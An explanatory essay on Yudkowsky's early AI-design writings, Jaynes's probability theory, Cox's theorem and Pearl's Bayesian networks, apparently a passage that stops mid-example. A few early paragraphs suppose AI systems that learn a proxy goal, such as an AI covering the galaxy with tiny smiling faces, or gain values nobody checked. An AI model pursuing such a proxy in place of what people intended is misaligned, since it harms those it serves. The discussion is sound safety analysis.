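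The day before the essay appeared, Hanson applied this to AI and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and "the right math-inspired architecture". Yudkowsky asked whether human babies don't develop in roughly that way. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then tell them many things. He said an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Large language models have since shown that each was half right. They start with very little built-in knowledge and learn from data, which Hanson thought impossible, but most of that data is text in which people had already written down what they knew.

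Machine learning also raised a difficulty, since it had already produced useful programs that nobody could read. Yudkowsky's answer, at least for the statistical methods he admired, was that their designers could often say "what kind of regularity the algorithm assumes and exploits", even if they could not follow each result. He accepted a similar gap in chess. To build a program that plays better than they do, programmers have to write a search for winning moves, and so give up the ability to predict the moves. They can still predict that the program will try to win. He wanted programmers to understand the procedure and its aim, but did not require a full account of everything the system has learned.

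### Trusting what nobody understands

Yudkowsky made his main argument about safety in the 2008 chapter, where he wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He compared AI with bridge-building. Engineers can't tell whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry a 30-tonne lorry, but they don't need to, because they choose a design whose strength they can calculate and then add a safety margin. Chip designers likewise make chips that multiply reliably by sticking to designs they understand.

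He feared that researchers would instead keep combining working algorithms until the result became intelligent, without deeply understanding the whole, and would then assume that it was friendly. Neural networks worried him because they were opaque, and because the people who had refined them for decades had not been thinking about long-term safety. He also distrusted programs produced by simulated evolution, because they do what the programmer asked under the conditions tested but may also do something else. More computing power would make it easier to build an AI from such parts, but he saw no reason it would make the AI friendly. His nightmare was a catalogue of mature, powerful techniques that could produce only unfriendly AI, leaving anyone who wanted friendly AI to redo thirty years of research.

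This argument shows only that the builders of an opaque AI have no grounds for confidence in it. To conclude that the AI will be dangerous, Yudkowsky relied on two further beliefs. He thought possible minds vary so much that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He also thought an AI's values had to be exactly right, because getting a single one wrong could mean "the difference between utopia or dystopia". Someone who expects training to produce roughly human values, and thinks those are good enough, can accept everything he wrote about opacity and still be much less alarmed.

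### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a well-known story. US Army researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly classified all 100 of the photographs they had held back for testing. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

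This probably never happened. Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, collects versions going back to 1992, and they contradict one another. In one, the network had learned the angle of the shadows, and in another, the difference between two rolls of film. Branwen traced the probable source to a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin in the 1960s. The LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences* includes an email in which Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a network that detected tanks, and standing up to say that one picture was obviously sunny and the other cloudy. According to Branwen, the researchers had prepared their data to avoid this problem. A similar story concerns a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That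 network existed, but its makers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

The statistical point does not depend on the story. A network that guessed would get all 100 test photographs right about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a perfect score shows that it has learned something, but not what it has learned. If every tank photograph is cloudy and every other one is sunny, the hypotheses "the right label depends on the tank" and "the right label depends on the clouds" predict every label equally well. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a million more photographs of the same kind would not change the odds, while a few photographs of tanks in sunshine would show which hypothesis is right. A Bayesian network trained on the same pictures would face the same ambiguity. Its advantage, if it has one, is that a person may be able to inspect it and see that its answer depends on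 the brightness of the sky.

Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001, Hibbard had suggested that machines learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that designers then build this in as the machines' basic motive. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also respond to a tiny picture of one. If so, a powerful enough AI might cover the galaxy with such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which an AI acts to obtain rewards, with one kind of neural network. Hibbard was right about the terms, but the worry applies to any algorithm that learns to recognise happiness.

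It also explains why Yudkowsky did not think testing could make an AI safe. A test is informative about later use only if later cases resemble the tested ones, and an AI that has become far more capable than its testers is in a new situation. Hanson asked why people could not watch an AI's values as it approached human level, slow its development if necessary, and learn something useful about what it would do later. They surely could learn something, but how much depends on whether they can think of the relevant changes in advance, as someone might have thought of photographing tanks in the sun.

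### Readable models and their goals

An explicit model can make an AI system less opaque, but a large one may not. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who say that it may be almost impossible to find out why a complicated neural network made a judgement, whereas a Bayesian network is "much more transparent to programmer inspection". A footnote adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. Sets of rules also become harder to understand as they grow, because a person can read 200 rules but can't learn how 100,000 work together by reading them.

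Even a perfectly readable model of the world leaves open what the AI will do with it. In decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Bayes' theorem governs P but does not restrict U. Two AIs could agree about every probability and still work against each other because they value different outcomes. Yudkowsky knew this, and told Hanson that Friendly AI needed new mathematics both to keep an AI's values stable while it rewrote itself and to choose those values. He admitted that he did not yet know how to build a Friendly AI. In the chapter he imagined pre-Copernican programmers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth. Their AI could correct that mistake by observing the planets if they had built it to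 reason well from evidence. If they had given it the wrong goal, better astronomy would only have helped it pursue that goal.

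## What did the essays take from E. T. Jaynes's theory of probability?

Yudkowsky's idea of how an AI should reason from evidence came largely from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis who died in 1998. Jaynes left a nearly complete manuscript, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, which his former student Larry Bretthorst edited for publication in 2003. By then the manuscript had been online for years and had a cult following, according to *Honesty in Inference*, a 2004 review of the book in American Scientist.

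### Probability as an extension of logic

Deductive logic gives an answer only when the premises settle the question. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes started from everyday cases where they don't, such as whether it will rain, but a person still has to decide what to do. He thought probability theory was the logic of such cases. He took a probability to measure how strongly the available information supports a statement, so it can change when the information changes even if nothing else does.

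Most statisticians of the 20th century were frequentists, who define a probability as the share of times an event happens in a long run of trials. To a frequentist, "the probability of heads is one half" describes a long series of tosses. Jaynes took it to mean that the speaker has no reason to expect heads rather than tails. He could therefore also assign a probability to a one-off hypothesis, such as "this patient has measles", which is not part of a series of trials.

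Jaynes imagined designing a robot that reasons, to keep personal opinion out of the rules of reasoning. He required that it represent degrees of plausibility by real numbers, that its reasoning agree qualitatively with common sense, and that it be consistent. A consistent robot uses all the relevant evidence and gives the same answer whenever it has the same information. Jaynes argued that such a robot must follow the rules of probability, and he relied on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946.

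### Cox's theorem

Cox assumed that a number represents how strongly someone believes a statement, given some background information X. He made two assumptions about how these numbers are related:

- The belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A.
- The belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in A and the belief in B given A.

He did not assume that anyone multiplies or adds the numbers. Let F be the unknown function that combines two beliefs into a belief in "A and B". Let z be the belief in A, y the belief in B given A, and x the belief in C given both. A reasoner can work out the belief in "A and B and C" by joining A and B first or by joining B and C first. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, sets out Cox's argument that the two routes must agree:

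F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

Cox proved that if a smooth function F satisfies this equation for all numbers, it is multiplication on a suitably relabelled scale. On that scale the beliefs obey the product rule:

P(A and B | X) = P(A | X) × P(B | A and X)

Cox then turned to "not". Denying a statement twice must restore the original belief, and "not" must also fit with the product rule. From these conditions he found that, after one more relabelling, P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. The sum rule follows, because "A or B" is false only when both are false. Leaving out X for brevity:

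P(A or B) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B | not A)
= 1 − P(not A) × [1 − P(B | not A)]
= P(A) + P(B and not A)
= P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives Bayes' theorem from the product rule in one more line. "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B). Dividing both sides by P(B) gives P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B).

Deductive logic is the special case of probability theory in which every probability is 0 or 1. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, so P(wet | rain) = 1. If it is certainly raining, the product rule gives P(rain and wet) = 1, so the street is certainly wet. If the street is certainly dry, P(rain and wet) = 0, and since P(rain and wet) also equals P(rain) × 1, it is certainly not raining. We can't deduce rain from a wet street, because someone may have washed it, but we can use probability theory to calculate how likely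 rain is. If it rains on 20% of days and the street is wet on 25%, the probability of rain given a wet street is 0.2 / 0.25, or 80%.

### Ignorance and maximum entropy

Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, described two forms of the mind projection fallacy. In one, people mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature. In the other, they conclude that an event has no cause because they do not know the cause. For example, the top card of a shuffled pack is already a particular card. A player who gives the ace of spades a probability of 1/52 is describing their own knowledge, and a dealer who has peeked can correctly give a different number. Jaynes also considered quantum mechanics an example of the fallacy and expected physicists to find hidden causes behind its random events, but few physicists agreed.

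If probabilities describe information, a reasoner with very little information still needs a starting point. Jaynes's best-known answer was the principle of maximum entropy: among all the distributions that fit the known facts, choose the most uncertain one. Entropy measures the uncertainty:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If someone knows only that a die has six faces, the principle of maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If they also know that its average roll is 4.5, instead of the 3.5 of a fair die, the probabilities rise steadily from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six. Any other distribution with that average would assume something extra about the die.

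### What Jaynes said about AI

Jaynes thought AI researchers were neglecting all this. In 1988 the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman published an eight-page article arguing that AI needed Bayesian inference. Twenty-six authors replied with 62 pages of criticism, and Cheeseman answered with 14 more. Jaynes sided with Cheeseman and compared the critics to a desperately ill patient who accuses the doctors of poisoning him.

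His main example was the "confidence factor", a number from 0 to 100 that some expert systems attached to their conclusions. He quoted an explanation by Dan Shafer, who insisted that it was not a probability. In Shafer's example, a patient has a fever if "the temperature is above 101" (Fahrenheit) and "the patient has been resting for an hour". Shafer listed three popular ways to get the confidence in both statements from the confidence in each: take the smaller number, the product or the average. He recommended a program called GURU because it offered seven ways.

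Jaynes replied that no such rule can work, because the answer depends on how the two statements are related. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have been resting and the other half exercising, and that 40% of the resting patients and 80% of the exercising patients have a high temperature. Then 60% of all patients have a high temperature. For the share who have both been resting and have a high temperature, the three rules give 50% (the minimum), 30% (the product) and 55% (the average). The right answer is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The average is impossible, because resting patients with a high temperature cannot outnumber resting patients.

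Jaynes was right about confidence factors, but he dismissed another objection too quickly. One of Cheeseman's critics had complained that Bayesian methods do not explain how to create hypotheses, and Jaynes said this was like criticising a computer "because it will not push its own buttons". But someone who has to supply a Bayesian program with its hypotheses has already done much of the reasoning, and Yudkowsky later made much the same complaint about the program that proved Socrates mortal.

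Jaynes predicted that AI would "continue to stumble about" until its researchers recognised that abandoning Bayesian probability had been "a disastrous error". Many researchers did adopt probabilistic methods over the next two decades. But the largest advances came later from neural networks, whose builders mostly did not carry out the calculations he recommended.

### A standard of rigour

Yudkowsky took a standard of argument from Jaynes as well as a theory. In *The Level Above Mine*, he recalled lending Jaynes's book to a friend, who said that Jaynes was like "a thousand-year-old vampire", meaning that he seemed impossibly powerful. Yudkowsky admired the way Jaynes refuted the supposed paradoxes of Bayesianism one after another. He wanted to master AI to the same degree, and admitted that he could argue forcefully about it but could not yet finish the job by writing out the equations.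 He also wrote that he had given up his own "precious theories" when he saw that they did not meet Jaynes's standard.

*Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* uses a fable to explain what this standard demands. Physics students touch a metal plate beside a radiator and find that the side near the radiator is cooler. They suggest convection or odd patterns in the metal, and none of them writes that this seems impossible. The teacher had turned the plate round just before they came in. The students could have used words like "convection" to explain any result, whereas the equation for heat flow would have ruled this one out.

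Yudkowsky then derived a way to score predictions, using a consistency argument like those of Cox and Jaynes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to a green flash and, if it comes, 25% to a blue flash next. That is the same as giving 15% to "green, then blue". He required the total score to be the same whether the two predictions are scored separately or as one combined prediction, so the scores must add when the probabilities multiply. A logarithmic score has this property, and forecasters expect to score best under it when they state their real probabilities.

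### Lawful thinking in a random world

In *Lawful Uncertainty*, published three days before the first of the essays on AI design, Yudkowsky argued that uncertain reasoning has laws too. His example was an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards asked people to guess whether the next card would be red or blue. The cards were in random order, and 70% of them were blue. People tended to guess blue about 70% of the time, which makes them right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Guessing blue every time would have made them right in 70%. Even people who earned a nickel for each correct guess over a thousand trials guessed blue only 76% of the time.

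Yudkowsky suspected that always guessing blue had not occurred to the subjects, because it looks nothing like the mixed sequence of cards. "A random key does not open a random lock", he wrote. He thought many theories of AI made the same mistake by trying to handle a messy world with a messy method.

The next day, in *Worse Than Random*, he applied this to algorithms that improve when a programmer adds randomness. A program trying to open a lock with 160,000 possible combinations might try 0-0-0-0 over and over. Random guesses would do much better, opening the lock after 160,000 tries on average. But a program that works through the combinations in order never repeats itself and needs only about 80,000. The random program beats the first one only because the first makes no use of the information from its failed tries.

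He similarly explained why some neural networks learn better with noise in their units. Without noise, he suggested, the training fits its examples too closely, as if someone saw nine coin tosses and concluded that the coin always produces that exact sequence. Noise blurs the examples, which partly cancels the mistake. He thought it would be better to correct the training procedure and keep the data clean.

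Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions, for intelligent opponents and for cases where using all the available knowledge would take too much computation. These exceptions apply to many problems. Suppose someone has to find out whether a million boxes are all empty or half of them are full. A person who always opens the same 20 boxes will fail if an opponent knows which ones and leaves them empty. Someone who opens 20 boxes at random will be fooled only about once in a million attempts, however the opponent fills them. Without randomness, a person could need to open 500,001 boxes to be certain of the answer.

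In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that most machine-learning researchers saw nothing odd in randomised algorithms, but he was "instantly suspicious" of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued the opposite, and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt largely sided with Aaronson in *The Power of Noise*. Engineers continued to use randomness successfully. *Why Be Random?* notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's champion Go program, makes random choices about which moves to explore. Yudkowsky's argument does not rule out such successes, but his suspicion was a poor guide to which methods would work.

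### The gap in Cox's theorem

The belief that reasoning under uncertainty has one set of laws rests partly on Cox's theorem, whose proof has a gap. The argument about "A and B and C" shows only that the two routes agree for degrees of belief that some chain of three statements produces. If there are only finitely many possible situations, there are finitely many such chains, and the equation may fail for other numbers. The mathematician Jeff Paris was the first to notice problems with the proof, in 1994, and added an assumption to repair it. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, then gave an explicit example in which the theorem fails without such an assumption.

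Halpern constructed a world of 12 possible situations where this happens. He started with ordinary probabilities and then altered a few of them by a tiny amount, δ. Each group of three situations fixes one value of F:

| Situations | Beliefs combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3/5 and 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 4 to 6 | 5/11 and 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 7 to 9 | 3/11 and 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 10 to 12 | 3/5 and 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

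Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives 3/19 by one route and (3 − δ)/19 by the other. No chain of statements in this world produces these three beliefs in a row, so the reasoner never runs into the contradiction. The beliefs satisfy both of Cox's assumptions, with a smooth F, but no relabelling turns them into probabilities.

Mathematicians can close the gap in several ways. Paris assumed so many situations that chains come arbitrarily close to every combination of beliefs, but that requires an infinite world. In a finite world, they can add irrelevant events, such as coin tosses. They can also require the same F to work in every possible world, which Halpern thought was close to what Cox and Jaynes had in mind, or assume that the equation holds for all numbers. Halpern first wrote that Cox had overlooked this last point, but later acknowledged that Cox had made the assumption openly in 1946.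 He still considered all of these assumptions strong and arguably unnatural.

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, avoided the problem with four different requirements, such as that irrelevant information must not change a belief. He did not assume that beliefs are numbers. From these requirements he proved that the probability of a statement is the share of the logically possible cases in which it is true. Every case the premises allow counts equally, so a reasoner can learn from experience only what the premises make it possible to learn. For example, if the premises don't connect one raven with another, the probability that the next raven is black stays at one half even after the reasoner has seen a hundred black ravens.

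Halpern's example is contrived, and nobody would want to reason with it, but it shows that consistency alone does not force anyone to use probabilities. The assumption that a single number can represent any belief may matter more in practice, because it means a person can always rank two beliefs, however unrelated. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still cites the theorem as proof that, under natural assumptions, probability is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths.

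### Priors and the cost of calculation

Even a complete proof would leave open where the first probabilities come from. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) points out that Cox's rules only relate one probability to another. The oldest answer is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. But the result can depend on how someone describes the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. The probability that a cube's sides are under 1 centimetre is one half if all lengths are equally likely, but only one eighth if all volumes are.

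In simple problems, enough evidence overwhelms almost any prior, but it may not when there are infinitely many hypotheses. In *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), the statistician Cosma Shalizi described how David Freedman and Persi Diaconis showed that a reasoner with a badly chosen prior can become ever more confident in a wrong model. One danger is that a hypothesis has merely memorised the data so far and, when it fails, is replaced by another that has memorised a longer stretch. Shalizi thought that in practice a prior often stops a model from fitting its data too closely, the same fault Yudkowsky had suspected in networks that needed noise.

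Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. A complete table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion entries, and one for 300 questions would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pearl's networks shorten the table by recording which quantities do not directly affect each other, but exact inference can still be intractable.

### A standard or a recipe?

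Steinhardt, once a convinced Bayesian, turned these difficulties into a general attack in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, which he posted on LessWrong in 2014. He listed eleven "myths", beginning with the claim that Bayesian methods are optimal.

One argument for that claim is that people whose beliefs follow the rules of probability can avoid combinations of bets that are sure to lose money. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to win exactly $1. Steinhardt objected that this advice was like telling a trader whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars to stop and check that no subset of the trades loses money. Another argument is a theorem that for any method of making decisions, some Bayesian method does at least as well.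 Steinhardt answered that the theorem does not identify which one, and that many Bayesian methods are terrible.

He then gave a problem that fits Bayesian assumptions but makes Bayesian calculation impractical. A researcher has a limited set of measurements of 1,000 unknown numbers, and has to find the only ten that are not zero. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten to compare. A standard frequentist method looks for numbers that fit the measurements while keeping the sum of their absolute values small. If the measurements are random, it almost always finds the answer quickly.

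Steinhardt's favourite example was betting on horses with advice from a billion people. A simple algorithm gives each adviser a weight and lowers it whenever the advice turns out badly. After enough races, the algorithm does almost as well as the best adviser, even if an adversary chooses the winners. With 10,000 races and losses between 0 and 1, the usual guarantee is that its average loss will be within about 0.03 of the best adviser's. This requires no assumptions about how the races work. Steinhardt added that if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the strategy is ordinary Bayesian updating.

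Yudkowsky replied that Steinhardt had misunderstood what Bayesianism was for. He regarded it as "a coherent background epistemology", a general account of correct reasoning, rather than a toolbox of algorithms. He thought that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He had made a similar claim about all successful reasoning in the 2008 post *Searching for Bayes-Structure*. In the problem of the 1,000 numbers, he thought the frequentist method was just an efficient way to find an answer that would also rate highly under Bayesian theory. He said he would change his mind only if someone refuted theorems such as Cox's and produced an alternative that survived the same scrutiny. Another reader then linked to Halpern's counterexample.

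Steinhardt asked why everything should have a Bayesian explanation, since frequentist methods had also solved many problems. A commenter mentioned an algorithm for discovering causal structure that works even when nobody knows how to write down the probabilities Bayes' theorem requires. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a later LessWrong post, argues that statisticians have mostly found new techniques by looking for what works, and that the search for Bayesian explanations has not been especially productive.

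Yudkowsky developed his distinction in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). Every maze that has a way through has a shortest path, whether or not the person inside can find it. Someone with a poor memory may do best to keep one hand on the wall, even though this often leads the long way round. Knowing that a shorter path exists may still inspire someone to make a map. Similarly, no heat engine can be more efficient than the ideal Carnot engine, which nobody can build, but engineers can look at where their own engines fall short of it.

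Treating Bayesian reasoning as a standard is a good answer to the complaint that exact Bayesian calculation is too slow, because a standard can be correct even if nobody can meet it. It also weakens the case for any particular kind of AI. If any algorithm may turn out to approximate Bayesian reasoning well, so may a neural network, and the standard alone is no reason to build a Bayesian network instead. Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that neural networks had solved many problems but that this "doesn't make them good epistemology". Even if that is true, they could still be the best way to build an AI.

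The comparison with engines also has a limit. An engineer can calculate the efficiency of a Carnot engine from two temperatures, but nobody can calculate what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from a million photographs, partly because nobody knows what prior it should start with.

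## How does a Bayesian network reason under uncertainty?

A computer can do the ideal Bayesian calculation exactly for a smaller problem if each quantity directly affects only a few others, though nobody can do it for a million photographs. Judea Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, worked out a way to do this in the 1980s. Yudkowsky referred his readers to Pearl's book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). In *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, Charniak (1991) also considered the book the best summary of the method, but noted that the ideas were "a product of many hands".

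### Rules with exceptions

In Yudkowsky's burglar alarm example, an owner who suspects a burglar because the alarm went off should drop that suspicion after learning of an earthquake. If the police told the owner about the burglar, the owner should still believe there was one, even after learning of the earthquake.

Pearl sorted the AI researchers who worked on uncertainty into three schools. The first avoided numbers and relied mainly on nonmonotonic logic, in which a program can withdraw its conclusions. The second invented new numerical scales, such as the confidence factors that Jaynes attacked. The third, which included Pearl, kept to ordinary probability.

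*The Certainty Factor Model* describes a small program whose rules have numerical strengths. In its example, Dr Watson, a neighbour and practical joker, calls Mr Holmes at work to say that Holmes's alarm is ringing, and Holmes decides to phone the more reliable Mrs Gibbons. The program has the rules "if Watson calls, then alarm", with a strength of 0.5, "if Gibbons calls, then alarm", with 0.9, and "if alarm, then burglary", with 0.99. Each rule runs from evidence to explanation. If a programmer adds the true rule "if earthquake, then alarm", the program can chain it to "if alarm, then burglary" and will then treat news of an earthquake as evidence of a burglary.

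A nonmonotonic logic can break that chain by adding an exception, as in "if alarm, then burglary, unless earthquake". Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, argued that this is a poor solution, partly because the list of exceptions never ends. If a car won't start, the battery is probably dead, unless the starter has burned out, or the tank is empty, or someone has pulled out the spark plugs, and so on.

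Adding exceptions to a rule can also block correct conclusions. Pearl imagined a boy called Joe and the rule that a child who can read is probably over seven. Joe's father is a professor of English, so Joe can probably read, but it would be silly to conclude from the father's job that Joe is over seven. Adding "unless the father is a professor of English" prevents that mistake, but it also prevents the right conclusion, that Joe is probably over seven, when someone tests him and finds that he reads like a ten-year-old.

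Pearl's explanation was that some rules lead from a cause to an expected effect, while others lead from an effect back to a cause that would explain it. A program should not look for explanations of something it merely expects. He sketched a logic that labelled each belief by the kind of rule that produced it, and it handled Joe's case correctly. But without numbers it could not tell strong causes from weak ones. Missing spark plugs fully explain why a car won't start, but old ones may not, so the battery could still be at fault if the plugs are old.

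Research on nonmonotonic logic, which Yudkowsky treated as a mistake, continued, and some of it moved closer to Pearl's work. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, combined retractable rules with different degrees of firmness. Bochman (2023), in *Default Logic as a Species of Causal Reasoning*, showed how to translate a well-known nonmonotonic logic into a form of causal reasoning that also covers Pearl's causal models.

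### A graph with tables

A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows between them, and a table of probabilities for each variable. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. A variable's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The arrows cannot form a cycle. People usually draw them from cause to effect. This direction matters for predicting the results of interventions, but the calculations below need only the probabilities.

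*Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, uses a version of Pearl's alarm. A burglary (B) or an earthquake (E) can set off the alarm (A), and two neighbours, John (J) and Mary (M), may phone the owner when they hear it. Arrows run from B and E to A, and from A to J and M. To get the probability of any complete state of affairs, one multiplies one entry from each table:

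P(B, E, A, J, M) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(J | A) × P(M | A)

For any number of variables, the rule is:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A Bayesian network factorises the joint probability of its variables into a product of each variable's probability given its parents. The product rule alone always gives a similar formula, but it conditions each variable on all the variables before it. The network leaves out those that make no further difference. For example, once an alarm is ringing, the chance that John will phone to report it doesn't depend on what set it off.

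Five yes-or-no variables have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of values, so a full table needs 31 numbers, and the last follows because the probabilities sum to 1. The network needs ten: one each for B and E, four for A, and two each for J and M. For 30 yes-or-no variables, a full table needs about a billion numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than five parents needs at most 30 × 2⁵ = 960.

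How many numbers the network needs depends on the order in which the builder adds the variables, and starting with the causes is usually best. In Russell and Norvig's example, starting with the phone calls produces a network that needs 13 numbers to describe the same probabilities, and an even worse order produces one that needs all 31.

Experts can also fill in a Bayesian network's tables one at a time without contradicting themselves. Any numbers from 0 to 1 are consistent as long as each row of a table adds up to 1, though they may still be wrong. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, pointed out that some other ways of entering probabilities do allow contradictions. For example, someone might estimate that any two of three coins land on different sides 90% of the time. No three coins can behave like that, because at least two of them always match.

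The tables also account for exceptions too numerous to list. A burglary without an earthquake sets off the alarm 94% of the time. The other 6% covers power failures, cut wires, a dead mouse stuck inside the bell, and every other reason the alarm might fail.

### When the alarm rings

Suppose the probability of a burglary on any given night is 0.001 and that of an earthquake is 0.002. The alarm rings with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 after a burglary only, 0.29 after an earthquake only, and 0.001 after neither. Over a million nights, the owner can expect:

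| What happened | Nights | Nights with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | 2 |
| Burglary only | 998 | 938 |
| Earthquake only | 1,998 | 579 |
| Neither | 997,002 | 997 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,516 |

There was a burglary on 940 of the 2,516 nights with an alarm, so the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to about 37%. If the owner then learns of an earthquake, only the rows with an earthquake still count. About two of the 581 alarms in those rows were on nights with a burglary, so the probability falls to about 0.3%.

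This pattern is known as explaining away. In Pearl's 1986 version of the story, Mr Holmes hears about the earthquake on the radio while driving home. Earthquakes don't deter burglars, so without the alarm the news would not have changed the probability of a burglary. It lowers that probability only because an earthquake would explain the alarm. The effect also works in the other direction. The alarm raises the probability of an earthquake from 0.2% to 23%, and finding a burglar in the house returns it to 0.2%.

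If the owner doesn't know whether an earthquake has occurred, an alarm is about 600 times as likely with a burglary as without one. If the owner knows an earthquake has occurred, this likelihood ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.29, or about 3.3. How strongly the alarm suggests a burglary therefore depends on what else the owner knows, which a rule with a fixed strength of 0.99 cannot represent.

The network can include a police report without a special rule. The report is another variable, with an arrow from "burglary". Suppose the police are 10,000 times as likely to report a burglary if there was one. If the owner has heard nothing about the alarm, the report raises the probability of a burglary to 91%, and news of an earthquake doesn't change it. If the owner knows about the report, the alarm and the earthquake, the probability is 97%.

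Pearl preferred arrows from cause to effect because the numbers on them are more stable. If burglaries became ten times as common, the programmer would change only the prior for burglary. The probability of a burglary given an alarm would then be 86%, although the alarm would respond to burglars as before. Someone using the rule "if alarm, then burglary" would have to notice that the rule's strength was out of date.

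### Reading independence from the graph

Two variables are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. They are conditionally independent, given a third variable, if this holds once the third is known. Pearl thought people find such judgements easier than estimating probabilities, and in a Bayesian network they can make these judgements by looking for three basic patterns of arrows.

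- In a chain, such as burglary → alarm → John's call, the ends are dependent until someone observes the middle. A call from John raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to 1.6%. If the owner can already hear the alarm, the call adds nothing.
- In a fork, such as John's call ← alarm → Mary's call, the two effects are also dependent until someone observes their cause. John's call raises the probability that Mary will call from 1.2% to 4%. If the owner knows that the alarm is ringing, the probability is 70% whether or not John has called.
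- In a collider, such as burglary → alarm ← earthquake, the reverse happens. The two causes are independent until someone observes their effect, and then they become dependent.

These percentages are based on the tables in lecture slides by M. Hauskrecht. In those tables, John phones 90% of the time when the alarm is ringing and 5% of the time when it is not, while Mary phones 70% of the time when it is ringing and 1% of the time when it is not.

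Evidence further down the graph can also make the causes in a collider dependent. If John calls and the owner has no other news of the alarm, learning of an earthquake lowers the probability of a burglary from 1.6% to 0.3%. In a larger graph, two variables are independent given the observations if every path between them is broken. An observed variable in the middle of a chain or fork breaks a path, and so does a collider if neither its effect nor anything that follows from it has been observed. A person can check this by eye, without any numbers. Pearl summarized these patterns in a 1987 paper, writing that causes of the same effect compete with each other and effects of the same cause support each other.

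### Counting evidence once

Adding up the rows of a table works for five variables but soon becomes impractical with more. Belief propagation avoids building the table by sending messages between neighbouring variables. According to Pearl's 1997 encyclopedia article *Bayesian Networks*, the networks grew out of work in the late 1970s on how people combine what they expect a text to mean with what they see on the page when they read.

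Messages that travel in both directions can cause the same evidence to be counted more than once. An unreliable hint that the pavement is wet makes rain more likely. Rain makes a wet pavement more likely, which seems to make rain more likely still, although there is no new evidence.

Yudkowsky explained Pearl's solution in *Fake Causality*, a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, using Pearl's own comparison with soldiers who want to count themselves. A soldier in the middle of a line sees one man in front and one behind, which makes three. If the man behind also reports seeing three, adding the numbers gives six, but some men have been counted twice. Instead, the man at the front says "one" to the man behind him, who says "two" to the next, and so on, while a separate count comes forward from the back. Neither count goes back to the men it came from, so nobody is counted twice. In a line of ten,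 the fourth soldier hears "three" from the front and "six" from behind, and adds one for himself to get ten.

Pearl's 1986 paper works through a murder trial with three suspects, one of whom is certainly the killer. The police have found the weapon, with fingerprints on it. The killer was the last person to hold it with a probability of 80%, and each of the others with 10%. In the graph, one arrow runs from "killer" to "last holder" and another from there to the laboratory's report. A separate arrow runs from "killer" to an alibi. The messages are as follows:

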